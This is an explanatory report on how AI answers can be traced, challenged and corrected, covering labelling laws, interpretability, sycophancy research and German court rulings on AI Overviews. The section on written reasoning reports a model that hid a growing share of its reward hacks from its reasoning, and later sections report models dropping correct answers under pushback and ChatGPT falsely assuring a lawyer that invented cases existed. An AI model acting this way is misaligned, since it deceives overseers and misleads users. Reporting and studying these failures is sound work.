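Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and that deadline has passed. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in.

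Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is AI-generated. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exception could cover a good deal of journalism. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote about 9% of newly published US news articles in whole or in part. Such an article in a European newspaper would need no visible label if an editor had reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it.

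Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has also applied to providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio that their systems generate, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The marks identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. The law does not cover text. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find in uploaded files and will be barred from knowingly removing it.

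Neither law does much for someone who reads a dose in a chatbot's own window, because that person already knows an AI wrote it. The European rule could matter more once the answer appears elsewhere. If a health website copies the answer and the mark survives, a reader can find out that this apparent second source may only repeat the chatbot. Neither law requires a company to reveal which documents an answer came from.

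### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. They generate this reasoning in the same way as any other text, so it is not a direct record of how they reached the answer. It can omit something that affected the result, and training can make such omissions more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example Google came across. During a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score in training without properly doing the task. For instance, a program might recognise its tests and return the expected results without solving the problem.

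Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning could have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking less.

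In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The first run was not part of training any Gemini product. At the end of it, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so its written reasoning remained useful for finding hacks but was much less useful for showing that none had occurred. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

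Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty, because a capable model may have less need to write down the step that a reader wants to inspect. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

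### Translating a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn them into ordinary language. One copy of a model writes a description of a set of activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, on the assumption that the description must then contain much of the information in the activations.

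In one example, the description showed that a model completing a rhyming couplet had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before writing the line. Anthropic also tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without seeing the training data, investigators who used the descriptions identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but those who used other tools did so in less than 3%.

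The descriptions can be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model was processing. A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but has no equally simple way to check a description of the model's reasoning. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that training does not require descriptions to be accurate or even readable, as long as they allow a good reconstruction. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

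Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are useful enough that the company now monitors its products with systems based on them. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence against dangerous behaviour, and the same weakness affects anyone who tries to use them to trace a factual claim. Even if a description correctly indicated that a model was recalling a standard adult dose, it would not identify the page from which the model had learned the dose.

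Internal activity can still help researchers trace a model's behavior to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and descriptions of its internal activity helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. Anthropic could do this because it had access to both, while users of a commercial chatbot normally have access to neither.

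### When a traced source is out of date

A claim can have a complete and accurate history and still be unsafe to rely on if the facts have changed since someone checked it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, July 2026) gives a formal account of this problem. In its main example, an AI agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field, but the record of the successful check stays in the text the agent works from.

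The agent could trace that record to a real check, whose result is still true of the old draft but is not evidence about the new one. According to Alglave and Cousot's account, the claim "the application is ready" is reliable only if the accepted facts and rules of passport renewal support it, the agent's sources support it, and nothing in the agent's working text contradicts it. The source must also support this particular claim, not just a similar one about an earlier draft. Before submitting the form, the agent also needs current evidence and Oma's permission.

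After the edit, no evidence shows whether the new draft is ready, so the claim is unsupported. If Oma had deleted a field and the rules showed that the form was now incomplete, the claim would be refuted. Records of where the evidence came from can help explain such failures by showing that a source is out of date or that later information has refuted it. The agent therefore has to record which draft it checked and when, not just that a check succeeded.

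Saving too little detail can cause the same trouble. Suppose the app saves only a small thumbnail of Oma's old passport, which looks the same whether the scan was clear or blurred. The app can later show that it received a scan, but not that the passport number was readable. A summary of a long conversation can similarly lose important distinctions.

Alglave and Cousot also conclude that a safeguard with incomplete information should let the agent act only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that fits what the safeguard can observe. If Oma can edit the form without the app detecting it, an edited draft and an unedited one look the same, so the agent has to check again before submitting. Alglave and Cousot assume that the app's designers have supplied the correct passport rules and interpreted the sources properly, so a safeguard built on their account could catch an outdated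 check but not a mistake in the rules.

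## What happens when a user disputes an answer with the AI itself?

A user who can't trace an answer to its origin can still object to it in the chat and see how the model replies. This takes seconds and needs no other source, but it is a useful check only if the reply depends on whether the objection is correct.

### How much a reply reveals

An objection can have four outcomes:

| | The model holds its answer | The model changes its answer |
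|---|---|---|
| The first answer was right | The user keeps a right answer | The user loses a right answer |
| The first answer was wrong | The error survives | The user may get a correction |

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions, 80 of them correctly, and the user objects to every answer. The chatbot changes 60% of its wrong answers (12 of 20) and 10% of its right ones (8 of 80). Of the 80 answers it keeps, 72 are right, so its accuracy on these is 90%, compared with 80% on all 100 answers before the objections. Of the 20 answers it changes, 12 were wrong.

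If the chatbot instead changes 40% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, it keeps 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A surviving answer is still right 80% of the time, so the user has learned nothing by objecting. The reply is informative when the correction rate differs from the abandonment rate. The difference is 50 percentage points for the first chatbot and zero for the second. If the abandonment rate is higher, a surviving answer is less likely to be right than before the user objected.

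Even with a large positive difference, the final answers can be less accurate than the first ones. If the first chatbot had started with 95 right answers, at the same rates it would have corrected three errors and made nine or ten new ones. The user would do better to treat a changed answer as a reason to check another source than to accept it.

Real replies do not always fit the table. When a question has many possible answers, the model may replace one wrong answer with another. It may also soften a claim without withdrawing it, which *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) treats as a separate outcome.

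### Doubt without evidence

Early experiments used objections that contained no argument. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged five AI assistants with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

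Training is a likely cause, because developers often train assistants on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views, other things being equal. They also tended to prefer truthful responses, so this training rewards both accuracy and agreement.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 experiments with ten models, seven tasks and five ways of expressing doubt. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. Yet every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It still lost about six points of accuracy, because most of its first answers had been right and changing a wrong answer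 did not always correct it.

The wording of the challenge affected how often the models changed their answers. When asked "Are you sure?", they changed 25% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. When the challenge began with "I don't think so", they changed 54% and 69%, although the extra words added no information about the question.

Newer models differ widely. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models, then challenged each answer in two ways.

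| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
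| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

Only Gemini 3 Pro had a clearly positive difference under both challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did fairly well when questioned but gave up most of its right answers when contradicted. GPT-5.2 did worst with the milder challenge, and a user who always accepted its second answer would have gone from 133 right answers to 67. Some of these counts are small, and the companies have since released newer models. But the results show that a model's steadiness under one phrase poorly predicts its response to another.

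Other 2026 tests also found that models change their answers when challenged, though not always as often. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15% to 34%.

### The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case about invented court decisions, ChatGPT did not correct a wrong answer when a lawyer questioned it. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how Steven Schwartz, who represented a passenger suing an airline, asked ChatGPT for cases to support an argument about a time limit. One case it supplied was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which does not exist. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT replied that they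 were all real and were in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of this exchange, which Judge Castel counted as evidence of bad faith. The first suggested that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him before at least one of the filings. In the second, he said he had asked only after the court demanded an explanation for the missing cases, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was answering without regard for the truth. It is therefore unclear whether the assurance contributed to the filings, but it was useless as a check on the cases ChatGPT had supplied.

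Schwartz had already done a better check, searching for the full Varghese decision, and it correctly turned up nothing. But he testified that he had not believed ChatGPT could make up a case. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty because the lawyers had submitted fake opinions and continued to stand by them after others questioned whether the opinions existed. Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

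### Objections that bring evidence

An objection can express doubt, propose another answer or supply evidence, and models respond to these differently. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested them separately on small open models. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user wrote only "I think that's wrong", it abandoned 71 of its correct answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones.

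When the user simply stated the correct answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%). But when the user stated a plausible wrong answer, it abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers (65%). Because the model gave in at similar rates in both cases, its agreement was very weak evidence that the user was right.

A user who already knows the right answer has little need to dispute a wrong one, so Tran also tested a more realistic challenge, in which the user supplies a sentence found by keyword search. Tran used questions that four models still got wrong when asked to answer again. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the correct answer, compared with at most 12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers, so a loosely related passage can do more harm than good.

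Bad evidence can also change a model's answer. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematics and medical questions, using objections that ranged from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of all cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%, most often when the objection included an invented citation.

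These figures are shares of all cases, so subtracting one from the other does not give the difference between the correction and abandonment rates. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also explains that the stronger objections came with fabricated support even when they argued for the right answer. A model that improved its answer in those cases had accepted fabricated evidence for a correct conclusion.

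The wording of objections can change a study's results. SycEval reported that models gave way more often when the user's objection came before their answer than after it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that only some of SycEval's objections named an alternative answer, and that naming one made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to follow the user. When both kinds of objection named an answer, models gave way more often to the objection that came after their answer in three of the paper's five tests.

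A detailed argument for a wrong answer can be especially persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave LLMs wrong suggestions in three ways. When the suggestion came with a mistaken solution that another model had written, average performance fell by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. This matters to anyone who pastes one chatbot's reasoning into another to settle a disagreement.

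Having the right evidence doesn't fully protect a model either. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received all the evidence they needed, but their accuracy still fell when a user insisted on a wrong answer, by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Under this pressure, gpt-oss failed to answer correctly 67 of the 468 questions it got right without it. It adopted the user's answer on only 19 of those 67 and declined to answer 34. Declining is safer than adopting the wrong answer because it at least gives the user a reason to look elsewhere.

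### Answers laid out as arguments

An ordinary chatbot reply doesn't show which step of the reasoning a user would have to refute to change the answer. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system that makes the steps explicit. A language model writes an argument for a claim and another against it, and can then write arguments for and against each of those. The model scores each argument from 0 to 1. A fixed formula, rather than the model, combines the scores into a verdict.

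Let b be the claim's starting score, s the strength of the support and a the strength of the attack. If the support is stronger, the claim's final score is b + (1 − b)(s − a). If the attack is stronger, it is b − b(a − s). The system labels the claim true if the final score is above 0.5.

Suppose the claim that an adult can safely take eight 1g paracetamol tablets in a day starts with a score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that the daily limit is eight tablets, scores 0.8. The opposing argument, that the limit for 1g tablets is four, scores 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the system wrongly classifies it as true. A user who notices that the eight-tablet limit applies to 500mg tablets can lower the supporting argument's score to 0.2. The claim's score then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the system classifies it as false.

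Freedman and colleagues proved that raising the score of an argument that favours the claim cannot lower the claim's final score, and that adding an argument against the claim cannot raise it. There is no such guarantee when a user objects in text to an ordinary chatbot's answer.

Freedman and colleagues tested the system with seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, drawn from general knowledge, reasoning and medical questions. It was broadly as accurate as the same models reasoning step by step, although some versions did worse. With GPT-4o mini, the best version scored 81% on the general claims, against 79% for step-by-step reasoning, and 71% on the medical claims, against 72%. These tests measured the system's first verdicts. The researchers illustrated how a user could correct a verdict, but left evaluation with people to future work.

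The guarantee also applies to mistaken objections. A user who wrongly raised the supporting score to 1 would push the dangerous claim further towards true. The system therefore ensures that a dispute takes effect but doesn't judge whether it is sound, which contestability also requires. The system's main advantage is that a pharmacist or colleague can see which argument the user changed and decide whether the change was justified.

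Training can help with ordinary chat. Laban and colleagues trained one small model on artificial conversations containing challenges, which reduced the accuracy it lost when challenged by 60%. Such training has to leave the model able to correct its mistakes, since a model that rarely changed any answer would also lose less accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning looks promising in this respect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that it reduced switching more when the original answer was right than when it was wrong.

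### When a model is better to argue with than a page

A model that changes its answer in response to good evidence but not bad would be more useful in a dispute than most printed sources. Unlike a medicine leaflet, a chatbot can explain to a reader that they have confused 500mg tablets with 1g tablets, and tell them where to find the strength on the packet. The reader can then check the strength without trusting the rest of the reply.

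Some models already come close to this in simple tests. In Tran's trivia experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 started with about 140 right answers out of 200. It corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when the objection named the correct answer, and abandoned only 8 of its right answers when the same kind of objection named a wrong one. These results don't show whether Phi-4 recognised the correct answers or would have accepted almost any suggestion on questions it did not know. In the second case, a user with a mistaken objection could replace one error with another.

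Experiments also tend to include a challenge to every answer, whereas people are more likely to object when something looks wrong. A knowledgeable user may improve the final answers even if the model always gives way, but the improvement then comes from the user's knowledge. Users who know little about the subject need a model that can tell sound objections from unsound ones more than experts do, but are less able to judge whether it has done so. They can ask it for evidence they can check elsewhere, or put the question to another model, though that model may make the same errors. A successful objection usually corrects the answer only in that conversation, and correcting it for other people may require a complaint to the company that runs the system.

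## Who has to correct a wrong answer, and can they be made to?

To correct a wrong answer for everyone, and not just in one conversation, someone must be able to change the system and have a duty, or at least a reason, to do so. Otherwise the next person to ask may get the same mistake, and a person the mistake concerns may never see it.

### What a dispute procedure needs

Contestability depends on a procedure with five parts. People need to be told that an AI system produced an answer or decision, and they need reasons specific enough to argue with. They also need a way to object and a reviewer with the power to change the result. A sound objection must lead to a remedy, such as a correction, a new decision or compensation. A feedback button under a chatbot's answer gives users a way to object, but they usually can't tell whether anyone will review the answer.

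In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to contest an AI-assisted diagnosis on four grounds: the personal data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and health professionals. For example, a patient with dark skin could ask how often a system misses skin cancers on dark skin and whether a doctor also examined the mole. A hospital could answer both questions from test results and its own records, even if nobody could explain how the system had classified the photograph of the mole.

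*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research and recommends that developers prepare for disputes throughout a system's life. Its framework includes explanations, human review on request, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also asks developers to keep monitoring quality after release. Without this, a successful appeal may fix one person's result and leave the underlying fault in place.

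In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban compare existing dispute procedures. Some set precise rules, while others set a general standard and leave the details to the organisation. US law on credit-card billing errors, for example, gives customers 60 days to object in writing. The card company must acknowledge the objection within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

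Kaminski and Urban also distinguish procedures that establish substantive rights from those that mainly guarantee a process. A reviewer needs some standard for deciding whether a result is wrong. If no rule required a chatbot's answers to be accurate, its developer could read every complaint and still reject them all.

### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

A dispute between Google and two Munich publishers shows how such a procedure can fail and what a court can add. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the name of one publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview stated that the company was indeed known for dubious business practices, then listed features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

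The Munich Regional Court's judgment, LG München I (2026), records that the overviews had connected the publishers to other companies associated with subscription traps. None of the linked pages made that connection. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, by email as well. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The overview later changed, and a new version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

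The publishers therefore had a channel, but no assurance that a reviewer would act or that the accusations would not return. The court gave them that assurance on 28 May with a preliminary injunction, a fast order that applies before a full trial (case 26 O 869/26). It prohibits Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google also had to pay 80% of the costs.

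Google argued that the order was unnecessary because the text had already disappeared. The court replied that overviews vary from one search to the next, so the same claims could return. Google could have removed that risk by signing an undertaking with a penalty for breaking it, but had not. Correcting an AI answer differs from correcting a web page because deleting one version doesn't stop the system from generating it again.

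The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. It did not ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because they had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found that neither overview contained that claim. But the first overview, as reproduced in LG München I, ends with a warning, in almost the same words, about a known scheme. A reviewer with the power to change a result can also make mistakes, which is one reason to have appeals.

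### Why the links did not protect Google

Under German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. The court rejected Google's argument that this limit also applied to AI Overviews, since they presented information from other sites. It treated the overview as Google's own statement and held Google directly responsible, because the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

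The court also thought that Google could check an overview by comparing it with its source pages. It left open whether this duty begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, since that could leave victims with nobody to hold responsible. Under that limit, Google could have ignored any complaint that required a thorough investigation, and the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims.

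At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI-written information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a statement does not normally escape liability just because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines that readers can understand without the article inside. The overview was also self-contained and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

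Readers who opened the links would have found no support for the supposed connection, which was a good reason to doubt it. But the links could not protect the publishers from readers who believed the overview without opening them. They also could not prove the accusation false, since Oumi found that many correct overviews link to pages that do not fully support them. Being able to check an answer may therefore help a user without making the user responsible for the answer's effects on someone else.

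Readers' doubts can still matter to liability. In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about accuracy and on the journalist's disbelief. The journalist had looked into the claim and never published it, so there was little sign of harm to Walters's reputation. The Munich publishers faced a different risk, because customers searching for their shop could see the accusations.

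### Google's appeal and other German rulings

Google responded that it designs overviews to reflect information on the web and that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It then announced an appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google's statement that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. The judgment was not final, and no decision on the appeal appears to have been published.

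Google may find support in a Berlin decision of 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company claimed that AI-written search content about imitation perfumes infringed its trademark and competition rights. The court rejected the claims. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand these texts as summaries of other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework. This conflicts with the Munich court's view of who is making the statement. But the Berlin court was deciding whether the text counted as Google's own commercial communication, not whether Google could go on making a false accusation after a complaint.

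The Aachen Regional Court followed Munich in September. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how AI Mode, a Google feature that writes longer answers, confused a doctor with another former professor and wrongly attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases to the doctor. The doctor complained to Google on 28 August, the day a colleague pointed out the answer, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. The court banned the false texts on 24 September, less than four weeks after the first complaint.

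According to the Aachen court, Google could easily have checked the complaint by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. This is a poor general method of review, because a model that tends to agree with users might also accept an unfounded objection from someone who wanted to hide a real conviction. The court had better evidence, because it had a sworn statement from the doctor and knew that the criminal case had involved another person.

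In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the principle that operators are responsible for what their systems generate, but does not discuss the Berlin decision. Courts that accepted this principle did not always grant a remedy. In one case Vetrugno cites, a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI overview, but dismissed the case because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in full, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports.

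Stricter liability could also leave users with fewer AI answers to consult. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google might withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if a higher court upholds the Munich ruling. Withdrawing would be harder for chatbot companies, because generated answers are their whole service. A duty to investigate specific complaints would be less drastic than liability for every error, but someone would still have to pay for the investigations.

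### What the law gives to whom

European law contains several rights to challenge AI output, but each belongs to a particular group of people.

| Legal basis | Who can use it | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 16 | A person about whom an organisation holds inaccurate personal data | Correction of the data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person significantly affected by a fully automated decision | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
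| AI Act, Article 86 | A person who considers that a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems has harmed them | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| German law on reputation | A person or company harmed by an unlawful statement | An order against repeating it |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people, not companies, so the Munich publishers could not use it. It gives individuals a right to correction, but that right can be difficult to apply to a language model, which has no editable entry for each person. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it by also blocking other information about the person.

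Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to reasons in such cases (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help.

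If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling connects explaining a decision with being able to challenge it, because people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. But it concerns decisions about people, and most chatbot answers aren't such decisions.

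Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part, such as when an employer rejects an applicant on the basis of an AI ranking. It entitles the applicant to an explanation but not to a new decision. Under the Act's original timetable, this right starts on 2 August 2026. But it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. Applicants will probably be unable to make much use of the right before then.

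The AI Act also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises AI products. The Munich court noted that this right is in addition to existing legal remedies. A complaint may lead the authority to investigate a company, but it doesn't entitle the person who complained to a corrected answer.

### The user who only received a wrong answer

If a chatbot tells a user that eight 1g paracetamol tablets a day are safe, the GDPR gives the user no right to have the dose corrected, because it is not personal data about them. Article 22 and Article 86 don't apply either, because the chatbot has not made a decision about the user. The Munich and Aachen rulings protected people described in false answers, not people who read them. The person most likely to act on the wrong dose therefore has no clear right to make the company correct it.

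A consumer association can sometimes act for people who receive false answers. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports on a chatbot that falsely told patients that the doctors at a cosmetic practice held specialist titles. A consumer association sued under competition law, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted an injunction in May 2026. The court held the practice responsible even if the practice had given the chatbot only correct data. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not final.

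Some users have won compensation themselves. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The answer linked to a page that stated the opposite. The airline argued that Moffatt could have read that page, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence in 2024, saying that customers should not have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

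Both cases concerned a company whose chatbot misdescribed the company's services. A general chatbot that gives a wrong dose has no such direct connection to the sale of the medicine, and its provider may tell users in the terms of use to check every answer. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require an injured person to prove fault. But it excludes information as such from its definition of a product, so it is uncertain how courts would treat a wrong dose. Any compensation would come after the injury, and the chatbot might still give others the same answer.

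### Whether people use a right to contest

Even a complete procedure may go mostly unused. Medicare Advantage is a useful comparison from outside AI. Its private plans, part of the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, often require approval before a treatment. A patient who is refused gets written reasons and can appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

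In 2024, insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for approval and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part, according to the latest annual figures from KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

For every 100 refusals, people appealed about 11.5 and won about 9.3. If the 88.5 unappealed refusals were all correct, only about 9 in 100 refusals were wrong, but if they were all mistaken, about 98 were. The true number is presumably in between, but the success rate of appeals is not enough to determine it, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, not because the insurer misjudged the evidence it had.

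In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs alleged that an algorithm for predicting how much care patients would need had an error rate of 90%. They based this figure on patients winning over 90% of their appeals. By the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, so the appeals provided little evidence about the accuracy of the other refusals. UnitedHealth denied that the algorithm made coverage decisions.

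The Medicare figures show that a right to appeal can leave most decisions unexamined even when appeals often succeed. They are not a basis for predicting how often people would formally dispute a chatbot's answers, or how often they would be right. Disputes could be more common because objecting in a chat takes less effort than appealing to an insurer. They could also be less common, because a user who believes a wrong dose has no reason to complain, unlike a patient who knows their insurer has refused treatment.

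## How often do people check AI answers, and how often is enough?

Someone usually has to check a wrong answer before anyone can dispute it. Records of online activity show that people seldom open the sources behind an AI answer. Whether they check too little depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

### What people click on

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on Google's AI Overviews. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer, and recorded their browsing with a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. The extension sent every search by the remaining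 295 to Google's AI Mode.

Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, Agarwal and Sen found that the overview cut organic clicks, meaning clicks to outside websites other than advertisers, by 39.8% and raised the number of searches with no such click by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, users made 0.37 organic clicks per search with the overview and 0.62 without it, and made none on 73% of searches with it, compared with 54% without. The groups with and without overviews behaved alike on searches that did not trigger one, so the overviews almost certainly caused the difference.

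If people click on fewer links because of Google's AI overviews, they aren't necessarily checking fewer answers. Before overviews, someone who wanted to know the maximum dose of paracetamol had to open a page to find it, so the click didn't check an answer they already had. With an overview, they rely on Google's summary of the page and may not notice if it leaves out the warning for people under 50kg.

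Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among those comfortable with AI tools. The effect did not differ reliably with how much people trusted AI information. Convenience may therefore explain more of the lost clicks than trust in the answers does, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect of trust. People with and without overviews were equally satisfied with their searches. This does not show that they were equally well informed, because a person who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

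Clicks on the links inside an overview are closer to checks, and they are rare. Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks on searches with an overview, that is about 3 clicks per 100 overviews.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) gives an even lower figure. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source inside the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

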